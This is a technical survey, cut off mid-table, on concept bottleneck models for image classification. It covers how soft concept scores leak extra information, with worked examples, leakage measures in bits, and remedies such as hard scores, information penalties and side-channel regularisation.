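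Suppose a network summarises a photograph in two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b. A classification head can recover the original numbers, since a = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and b = (3s₁ − s₂)/7, and then classify the photograph as if there were no concepts. Real networks have many more activations, but these often vary in far fewer independent ways than there are activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations vary linearly in m independent ways, m random scores are generally enough to recover them exactly. Adding concepts can therefore raise accuracy regardless of what the concepts are called.

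Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with two lists of irrelevant concepts, one taken from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and the other made of random strings of letters. With either list, CBMs with a linear encoder and a linear head exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the concepts between them need not restrict the prediction. When the researchers made the encoder non-linear, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, which suggests that the content of the list had begun to matter.

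They also tested relevant concepts written by GPT-3, an older language model. With a standard image network, the non-linear CBM reached 85.5% on ImageNet100, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier that used the network's output directly. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the figures were 35.4% and 47.3%. With the strongest combination of models, the CBM nearly matched the linear classifier on ImageNet100, at 96.1% compared with 96.6%. This result is the best support for the reply, but the concept scores were still continuous, and Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of whether they carry information beyond the concepts. Such information can make a large difference when the list of concepts is incomplete, as Espinosa Zarlenga found with a shortened version of CUB.

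For the robot data, Skirzyński and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write twelve concepts, and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to label them. The resulting CBM was right for 72.7% of robots, and supplying the true concept values lowered this to 64.1%. The lower figure doesn't measure the concepts' completeness, because the CBM's head was trained on CLIP's scores and couldn't make good use of true values. The same problem occurred with the twelve discovered concepts. When CLIP labelled them, supplying their true values gave just 53.6%, although a head trained on those true values had reached 85.7%.

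A fair test would label the proposed concepts correctly for each robot and train a new head on those labels. It would also need robots with features that were absent when the language model wrote the list. Such a test may be impossible for some tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that automatic methods work only if people can put the concepts into words and a general-purpose model can recognise them.

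## Leakage: extra information in concept scores

Leakage is information in a concept's score beyond the value of that concept. The head receives a number for each concept, and that number can depend on other things in the photograph. As a result, the head often does much better than guessing when two species share every concept on the list. Leakage can raise task accuracy without changing any displayed concept. When the inputs change, it can also make the answers wrong while the displayed concepts stay right.

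### Two scores that both round to "yes"

Suppose species A and B both have striped chests, and "striped chest" is the only concept. In the training photographs, A always sits among reeds and B on open grass. The encoder detects the stripes every time, but reeds raise its score, so every A gets 0.95 and every B gets 0.65. Both scores round to "yes", which is correct. The head receives the unrounded scores and learns to predict A when the score is above 0.8 and B otherwise.

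The table shows what happens to this model, with equal numbers of both species, when the photographs change.

| Photographs | Score for A | Score for B | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.95 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
| Duller camera | 0.75 | 0.55 | 100% | 50% |
| A on grass, B among reeds | 0.65 | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |

The duller camera lowers every score below 0.8, so the head predicts B for every bird. When the birds swap backgrounds, the head gets every species wrong. The rounded concepts are correct in all three rows. A head that received only the rounded values would be right half the time in each row, so the leak improves accuracy only while the backgrounds and the camera stay the same.

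### Why training allows it

The concept penalty trains the encoder to give striped birds high scores and other birds low scores, but it doesn't require all striped birds to have the same score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish between encoding all the information about a concept and encoding only that information. Ordinary training requires only the first. In the worst case, they point out, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly.

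Leakage can occur even if the encoder never sees the answers in training. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, demonstrated this with four clusters of points on a plane:

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | no | 0 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | 1 |

The concept doesn't help to predict the answer, since both answers occur with each of its values. To learn the concept, the encoder only has to draw a line between the two lower clusters and the two upper ones. But the score it gives a point also depends on the point's distance from that line. From lowest score to highest, the clusters have the answers 0, 1, 0 and 1, a pattern that a flexible head can learn. Soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for hard scores.

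Encoders also keep information that the task doesn't need. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to name the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes, where the scene's orientation is irrelevant. The scores of an ordinary CBM still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, and the vectors of a concept embedding model removed 40.9%.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues score two forms of leakage, one concerning the answer and the other concerning the other concepts. Both compare what a concept's score reveals with what its true value reveals. Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i its score and Y the answer. Leaving aside any rescaling, the excess information is:

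- Concepts-task leakage: I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)
- Interconcept leakage, for two different concepts i and j: I(Ĉ_i;C_j) − I(C_i;C_j)

The subtraction keeps legitimate connections between concepts from counting as leakage. Birds with grey legs may tend to have grey bills, so even a leak-free score for one gives some information about the other. In the example with the reeds, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit, so the concepts-task leakage is 1 bit.

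One of Parisini and colleagues' examples is an answer that is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, or y = c₁ OR c₂. Suppose that each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, and that an encoder gives these scores for c₁:

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Score for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.35 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 |

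All four scores round to the right value. The answer is "yes" three quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If c₁ is present, the answer is certain. If c₁ is absent, which happens half the time, the two answers are equally likely and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The true value of c₁ therefore gives 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The score gives all 0.81 bits, because 0.05 always means "no" and the other scores always mean "yes". The concepts-task leakage is the difference, 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits.

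The score also reveals c₂ whenever c₁ is absent, which is half the time. The true value of c₁ reveals nothing about c₂, so the interconcept leakage is also 0.5 bits. This leak can't raise the best possible accuracy, since c₁ and c₂ together already determine the answer, but it can make the head's weights misleading. A head could be right every time without using the score for c₂, and its weights would then suggest that c₂ has no effect on the answer.

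Both measures have practical limits. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that researchers can only estimate the information in soft scores, because the scores are continuous. Detection errors can also hide a leak, because they reduce I(Ĉ_i;Y) and may cancel the increase from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues use I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i), the information about the input X that remains in the score once the true concept is known. Errors don't cancel leakage in this quantity, but it counts ordinary detection errors and irrelevant details as well as useful leaks.

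### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared each with an "oracle", a head that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. The oracles' typical errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The models' concept scores must have carried information about the grade that the concepts themselves lacked.

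Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent models performed about as well as the oracle, and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice. However, their sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, so sequential training may be less safe than the first conclusion implies.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then demonstrated leakage in a sequential model. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values gave no information about the answer. The encoder learned the concepts without seeing the odd-or-even labels, and the head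 then learned to predict those labels from the encoder's scores. The model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This happened because the scores still varied with the shape of the digit. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

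*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how joint training could encode the class in the concept scores. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts can't separate them. But an encoder that recognises a cat could make its score for "fur" slightly higher than its score for "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. The head could then tell cats from dogs just by comparing the two scores.

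They also trained soft and hard models on CUB. In their hard models, the head learned from the true yes-or-no concept values. For each prediction, they sampled 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the encoder's probabilities and averaged the head's predictions.

| Model | All-correct rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
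| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the soft model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 0.1% of photographs but the species correctly for 82%. Koh and colleagues used the same nominal weight but got about 97% of individual concepts right, so the two studies probably scaled the penalty differently. A head can predict the right species despite a few wrong concepts, so a low all-correct rate doesn't prove leakage, but a rate close to zero is hard to explain without it. The comparison with the hard models is less conclusive because the hard models had a more complex head and trained for longer.

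### Conditions that increase leakage

When a concept list omits information relevant to the task, the encoder can improve accuracy by leaking that information through the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, with the answer "yes" when at least two were positive. They labelled the signs of the first two numbers as concepts and left out the third. The true values of those two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, so predictions based on them alone can be at most 75% accurate. Jointly trained CBMs exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less.

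To find out where the missing information was, the researchers tried to predict the third sign from each concept score. Each score gave an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was about 0.65 when the third sign was on the list, so completing the list reduced the leakage but didn't end it. The researchers also tried adding an unlabelled third unit to absorb the missing concept, but this didn't work reliably, and what the unit learned varied widely between training runs.

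When concept supervision is weak, leaking information through a concept score adds little to the total penalty. The usual concept penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.43 for a score of 0.65. With λ = 0.01, lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.65 adds only 0.0038 to the total penalty. If the lower score lets the head tell apart two species that were equally likely, the species penalty falls by up to ln 2, or 0.69. Joint training therefore strongly favors creating a gap between the two species' scores. A larger λ weakens this effect, but the clusters and the digits show that scores can leak even when the answer has no influence on their training.

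A score can also hold more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, made by drawing random boundaries through images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the accuracy of predicting whether a digit is odd or even.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

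The advantage of soft scores grew from about 3 points to 14. The form of the score also affects accuracy. On another artificial dataset, where the true concepts supported 74.5% accuracy, unbounded scores gave 95.9% and scores squeezed between 0 and 1 gave 89.5%.

Vectors can hold more extra information than single numbers, though they don't always leak more. Almudévar and colleagues used pictures of a robot arm holding an object and left horizontal position off the concept list. An ordinary CBM's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about that position, while a concept embedding model's vectors removed 43.2%. On CUB, the two models were almost equal on the same measure, at 3.8% and 3.9%. A head that is too simple to combine the true concepts correctly can also encourage leakage.

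### Where species information enters the CUB scores

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues traced how information about the species gets into the concept scores. They trained encoders on concepts alone, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores. The classifier had no other access to the photograph, so its accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain. In the standard network, a score can depend on the whole image. The researchers then used restricted networks, in which each score comes from a single square patch.

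| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy, soft scores | Species accuracy, hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

With 33-pixel patches, the recoverable accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, not far above the 37.5% achievable with the true per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information came from context beyond a local patch. Concept accuracy fell as well, so some of the drop in recoverable accuracy must have another cause. A small patch may not contain a whole wing, so the encoder can miss a pattern that is present. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

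Rounding barely changed the result for the whole-image network, so the species information was mostly in the pattern of "yes" and "no" predictions. The copied labels explain this, because an encoder that reproduces a species' 112 values also identifies the species. Such predictions contain no extra information relative to those labels, so the formulas above would show no leakage. But they contain a great deal of extra information if "grey leg" is supposed to mean a grey leg visible in the photograph.

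The decimals mattered more when the encoders learned from the original per-image labels. Rounding the displayed scores lowered the recoverable accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8% for a concept embedding model and from 57.2% to 52.1% for an ordinary CBM.

Joint training added species information even to the patch-based scores. It raised the recoverable accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. A small λ encourages this trade-off, which here resulted from changing only the training objective and keeping the same network.

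Saralajew and colleagues also examined which part of the bird each score depended on. In the patch-based model, they could trace a score to the exact patch that produced it. With copied labels, this patch was close to the correct part for 80% of the head concepts they tested but only 18% of the body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, so an encoder trained on copied labels could predict wing and tail features from the head. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2021. Their maps of the pixels that influenced "leg color" did not highlight the leg, although the researchers doubted the mapping methods were suitable.

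The researchers used a blurring test to compare against concept embedding models, which have no such patches. They blurred the body part named by a concept and measured how far the score fell, then did the same with a random region or an unrelated body part.

| Model | Range of scores | Named part | Random region | Unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
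| Concept embedding model | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Blurring the named part barely changed the embedding model's concept scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of the tests. The size of the drop in scores is somewhat misleading, because probabilities near 1 change little even when the evidence weakens. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.956 reduces the odds from 99:1 to about 22:1. The comparison between parts is more informative, because blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect as blurring the named one.

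### Hard scores

The simplest remedy is to round the scores before they reach the head. This removes all the information in the decimals, so the head would no longer be able to separate species A and B by their backgrounds. Margeloiu and colleagues favoured independent training, because the head then never learns to exploit patterns in the encoder's scores. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), independent training with hard concepts lowers accuracy because the encoder and the head can't adapt to each other.

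Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which may be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for every point with answer 0, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and hard scores 51.9%. As a compromise, they ran the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, rounded the score each time and averaged the results. The runs disagree more when the encoder is less certain, regardless of how far a point lies from the boundary. Accuracy with this method was 95.2% on the ambiguous data and remained at 49.7% on the four clusters where the concept was useless.

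That average still counts as leakage under the formula for concepts-task leakage, because it contains information about the answer that the concept's true value doesn't. Lockhart and colleagues count it as legitimate uncertainty. Which description is right depends on whether the score should represent the concept or the encoder's confidence in it, and that can't be determined from the formula.

Another weakness of hard models is that they usually predict each concept separately, so they may report both fur and scales on the same animal. Havasi and colleagues predicted the concepts one after another, using the earlier values as inputs for the later ones. On CUB, this brought the hard model's task accuracy to within a point of the best soft model's. Predicting concepts in sequence can be slow, however. On hospital records, one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

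Better predictions don't help when the concept list is incomplete. For that case, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units. This moves the extra information out of the concept scores, but the head still uses that information.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts. For example, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries that gave 100 meaningless hard values, which predicted with 78% accuracy whether a number was odd or even. That information belongs to the concepts' true values, so it isn't leakage as defined here. But a person who checked all 100 values would still learn nothing about why the model gave its answer.

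### The information penalty of Minimal CBMs

The Minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues keeps the soft scores but penalises differences in score between inputs with the same concept value. The penalty is meant to reduce I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that the unbounded score Z_j for concept j carries about the photograph X beyond the concept's value C_j. It pushes the distribution of the score given the photograph to match a distribution that depends only on the concept.

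Both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The first is centred on z_j, the encoder's output for the photograph. The second is centred on m_j, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The mismatch between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres, so training minimises

Σ [Ly + λ Lc + γ Σ_j ½(z_j − m_j)²],

where the outer sum runs over the training photographs and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences between them harder for the head to use.

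In the example with the reeds, the probabilities 0.95 and 0.65 correspond to unbounded scores of about 2.94 and 0.62, with penalties of ½(2.94 − 3)² = 0.002 and ½(0.62 − 3)² = 2.83. The encoder can avoid the larger penalty by raising the score for birds on grass until it matches the score for birds among reeds, so that the score no longer depends on the background.

Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the scores revealed about factors that weren't on the concept list, beyond what the true concepts revealed. Each table cell gives the percentage of uncertainty about those factors that the scores removed, followed by task accuracy, also as a percentage. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

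| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Computer-generated scenes | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

A strong penalty removed all the measured leakage on the robot arm and the generated scenes. Task accuracy fell sharply because the model had to predict the object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about it. Almudévar and colleagues regard this loss as the expected result of a real bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage can be useful when concepts are missing.

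The measurement of leakage in the generated scenes was also incomplete. With a low γ, measured leakage about the hidden factors, the colours of the floor and the wall, was only 2.5%. Yet the head predicted the shape correctly every time, although the concepts seem to support only about 30% accuracy. The scores must still have contained information about the shape, which the researchers didn't test for.

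The penalty worked less well on photographs, removing hardly any of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult for varied images. Developers also have to choose γ without being able to measure unlabelled factors.

On CUB, the penalty also does not discourage an encoder from inferring the leg colour from the species, because labels are copied across all images of a species and the inferred colour still matches the label.

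### Whether better concept detection lowers leakage

Better detection doesn't reliably lower leakage when the scores are soft. Every model that Almudévar and colleagues tested on the robot arm and the generated scenes had 100% concept accuracy, but the share of hidden information in the scores ranged from zero to more than 40%. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage, though low accuracy can be a sign of it, as in the soft model with λ = 0.01.

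Accurate detection matters more for hard scores, which can leak only through their errors. A hard prediction that is wrong 3.6% of the time (the ordinary CBM's rate on CUB in the study by Xu and colleagues) can carry at most 0.22 bits of information beyond the concept's true value. At an error rate of 1%, the limit falls to 0.08 bits. Across 112 concepts, that is still about 9 bits, more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 equally common species. The errors of real encoders are unlikely to carry this much information, but the limit reaches zero only when every hard prediction is right.

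## How the head uses concept scores and embeddings

The head can combine the concepts badly and give a wrong answer even if the list of concepts is complete and every concept prediction is correct. It can also give accurate answers when the concepts are meaningless or when it uses information that the displayed scores don't contain.

### Rules that a linear head cannot compute

In the example of the hall light with two switches, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A linear head computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts "on" if the total is above zero. To be right for all four positions, it has to meet four conditions:

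- both switches down: b ≤ 0
- only switch 1 up: w₁ + b > 0
- only switch 2 up: w₂ + b > 0
- both switches up: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, however accurate the concepts are.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) tested heads on two problems of this kind. Each of the 5,000 examples described an image with one to four shapes, each a square or a circle and either orange or blue. The heads received the true shape and colour of every object. In the exclusive-or task, an image belonged to the first class if it had an orange square or a blue circle but not both. In the counting task, it belonged to the first class if it had exactly one blue shape.

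| Head | Exclusive-or | Exactly one blue shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Small neural network | 95.3% | 98.2% |

Every error in the table happened with perfect concepts. The linear head's results are also poorer than they look, because always choosing the larger class would be right about 56% of the time in the first task and 59% in the second if all numbers of shapes, forms and colours were equally common.

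A linear head can compute many rules that involve several concepts. For example, it can compute a diagnosis that requires at least three of five symptoms by giving each symptom a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 2.5, although Turan and colleagues give this as an example of a non-linear rule. It can't compute a rule that requires exactly three symptoms, because a fourth symptom would have to reverse the effect of the third.

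Developers can keep a linear head if they add a concept for the combination. With "both switches up" (c₁c₂) as a third concept, the head can compute c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, which equals 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. But Turan and colleagues point out that such concepts are harder to detect and understand, and a concept like "exactly one blue shape" may be useless for any other task.

They also compared linear and non-linear heads that received the same concept scores, on real and computer-generated images. The non-linear head raised accuracy from 58.8% to 70.1% on COCOLogic, a set of everyday photographs whose classes follow logical rules, but only from 68.6% to 69.0% on ImageNet. Some of the gain on COCOLogic may come from leakage rather than a better rule, because a flexible head can exploit leakage that a linear head can't, as in the four clusters of points studied by Lockhart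 and colleagues.

On CUB, the linear head identifies almost every bird from the true species-level concepts, so the head is not the obstacle to correct decisions. Parisini and colleagues found the same on a skin-lesion dataset with 18 concepts.

Vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model, may also fail at the last stage. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) notes that these models can struggle to recognise basic shapes, and cites research suggesting that the language model may be the cause even when the encoder's output is adequate. If so, the image information reaches the last stage but doesn't affect the answer. This evidence is much weaker than the tests with true concepts, because it is only a brief summary of work on models from 2025 or earlier.

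### How a poorly matched head increases leakage

In joint training, the encoder can make up for a head that is too simple. Suppose it gives these scores for the two switches:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | off |
| down | up | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | on |
| up | down | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | on |
| up | up | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | off |

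All the scores round to the correct values, and a linear head that predicts "on" for sums above 1.25 is always right. But each score now depends on both switches, which is interconcept leakage. With the true values, the sums would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head would be right only when both switches were down.

Parisini and colleagues tested for this effect on three artificial datasets. They added non-linear terms to the rule that determines the answer, then trained joint CBMs with linear heads on the original and altered versions at three levels of concept supervision. The altered rule led to more leakage in seven of the nine comparisons, and stronger supervision generally didn't remove the increase.

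They also trained a linear head on the true concepts to check that the altered rules were too hard for it. Its accuracy was 100% with the original rules but 68.7%, 80.7% and 85.9% with the altered ones. The lowest figure is puzzling because the altered formula for that dataset amounts to "c₃ and at least one of c₁ and c₂", which a linear head can compute exactly by checking whether 2c₃ + c₁ + c₂ is at least 3. The results for that dataset are therefore hard to interpret.

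An unsuitable head and an incomplete concept list both reduce the accuracy achievable from true concepts and encourage leakage. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible head does much better, the linear head was the problem. If even the most flexible head does poorly, the concept list is probably incomplete.

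### When two linear layers act as one

Many recent CBMs use an existing image network and add a linear layer that computes the concept scores. Let z be the d numbers that the network outputs for a photograph, and W_c the k × d matrix of weights that turns them into k concept scores. A linear head for L classes has an L × k matrix of weights, W_f. The totals for the classes are then

W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz,

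where W is a single L × d matrix. Everything after the image network is equivalent to one ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues point out that this happens even if developers train the two layers one after the other.

Whether the concepts still restrict the model depends on the rank of W_c, the number of independent directions in z that the scores preserve. Suppose V is the best linear classifier that someone could train on z without any concepts. If W_c has rank d, which requires at least d concepts, the head can use the weights

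W_f = V(W_cᵀW_c)⁻¹W_cᵀ.

Multiplying this by W_c gives exactly V. The head can therefore reproduce the classifier whatever the concepts mean.

If the rank is lower than d, some changes in z don't affect any concept score. The head can then reproduce V only if those changes don't affect V's totals either. A short list of concepts can therefore restrict even a fully linear model. (Only directions in which the network's outputs actually vary count, as in the result by Schmalwasser and colleagues.)

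The two meaningless scores from the earlier example, s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b, have rank 2. If the best classifier gives a species the total 4a + b, the head can compute it by adding the two scores. But if the second score were 2a + 4b, twice the first, the rank would be 1 and no head could compute 4a + b from the scores.

A random weight matrix almost always has full rank. This explains how Tapli and colleagues could get over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts. Nobody can check whether a photograph shows "hboxpfschan", but the string can still appear as a reason for the model's prediction.

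Tapli and colleagues conclude that such models behave the same regardless of the concept list. This is exactly true only if the scores preserve all the information the best classifier needs and training allows the head to use the necessary weights. Training often penalises large or numerous weights, which can favour one list over another.

Their non-linear encoder has two linear layers and sets negative numbers between them to zero, so no single matrix can replace the calculation. But this change doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest, since the usual CUB encoders are also non-linear and their scores still contain a lot of information about the species. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely replace the concept list with an irrelevant one to see whether accuracy falls.

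Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used a different check on CUB. They gave trained heads the true concept values but shuffled which concept went to which input. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species. The drop shows that the heads don't rely only on how many concepts are present, but it doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because a head trained on random strings would also fail on shuffled inputs.

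### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives the head a vector for each concept instead of a single score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed it to keep task accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete. It processes a photograph in five steps:

1. An image network summarises the photograph as a list of numbers, h.
2. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into two vectors, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent".
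3. A scoring function computes from these vectors the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. This is the displayed score, and the concept penalty applies to it.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the probability: cᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.
5. The head, usually a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts and predicts the answer.

With CUB's 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, the head receives 1,792 numbers, while a person sees 112 probabilities.

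Both vectors depend on the photograph, so "present" doesn't have one fixed vector. Suppose species A and B both have striped chests, and the model produces these vectors of two numbers for "striped chest":

| Species | Present | Absent | Displayed score | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.95 | (1.8, 0.95) |
| B | (2, −1) | (−2, 0) | 0.95 | (1.8, −0.95) |

The displayed scores are identical and correct, so rounding them would make no difference. The head can still separate the species by the sign of the second number. If that number varies with the background, the model can fail in the same way as the one that relied on the reeds.

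Training prepares the model for interventions. Each concept in each photograph has a 25% chance of having its predicted probability replaced with the true value, 0 or 1. The mixed vector is then exactly the "present" or the "absent" vector, and the species penalty adjusts only that vector. When a person later corrects a probability from 0.1 to 1, the head receives the full "present" vector instead of a mixture that is 90% "absent". In the example, setting the score to 1 would give (2, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B, so the extra information about the species would remain after the correction.

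This practice can have a side effect that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage, in which the vector that matches the concept's true value becomes more informative about the answer than the other vector. A person who supplies the true value then also selects the more informative vector. The researchers found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

The extra information appears to be the main source of these models' accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues compared concept embedding models trained with different settings, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the answer, but it didn't follow concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed task accuracy.

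Vectors can also overcome the limits of a linear head. In tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, concept embedding models outperformed ordinary CBMs by an especially wide margin on tasks such as exclusive-or, although all the models had similarly high concept accuracy. The vector for one switch can contain information about the other switch, or even about the light itself, in which case the head no longer has to compute a difficult rule.

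Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see the additional content as a strength. They trained a model on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts and then used its vectors to predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a model that had unnamed extra units instead of concept vectors. They take this as evidence that the vectors capture meaningful properties of the birds. Some of this accuracy could come from the true values of the 28 concepts alone, because the features of a species occur together, and the rest is leakage as defined here.

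### Side channels

A side channel gives the head information about the input that is not in the displayed concepts. The vectors of a concept embedding model act as a side channel, because people see only the concept probabilities. Other models have a separate side channel, often a set of unnamed units next to the concepts.

Developers sometimes add a direct path from the image network to the final stage because the concepts may not distinguish every class. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothes-sorting model that has the concept "tops" but no concept that separates T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The paper's design divides the image network's output into one part that predicts the concepts and another that goes directly to the final stage.

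In a simple linear version, the totals for the classes are W_f c + Ur, where c holds the concept scores, r holds the numbers in the side channel, and U is a matrix of weights for those numbers. For a shirt, the concept "tops" might add the same amount to the totals for all three kinds of top, so the side channel determines which of them scores highest. The side channel can also override the concepts. If "tops" puts "shirt" ahead of "trousers" by 2 points, but the side channel puts "trousers" ahead by 3, the model wrongly predicts trousers, even though the displayed concept is correct and the head's weights for it are sensible.

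In the extreme case, the side channel determines every answer and the concepts are shown but have no effect. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore regularise the side channel to encourage predictions based on concepts, and they propose a measure of how much predictions depend on the side channel. They also let developers specify which concepts may influence which classes. This restriction makes mistakes easier to trace to a concept, but a mistake from the side channel still has no named cause.

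### Measuring how much the head bypasses the scores

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much of a model's accuracy on CUB can be recovered from its displayed concept scores. To do this, they fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the frozen scores. The bypass gap is the model's task accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on the soft scores. For the concept embedding models, they fitted a second probe to the embedding vectors. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

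| Concept labels | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level | Concept embedding | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 | 75.0 |
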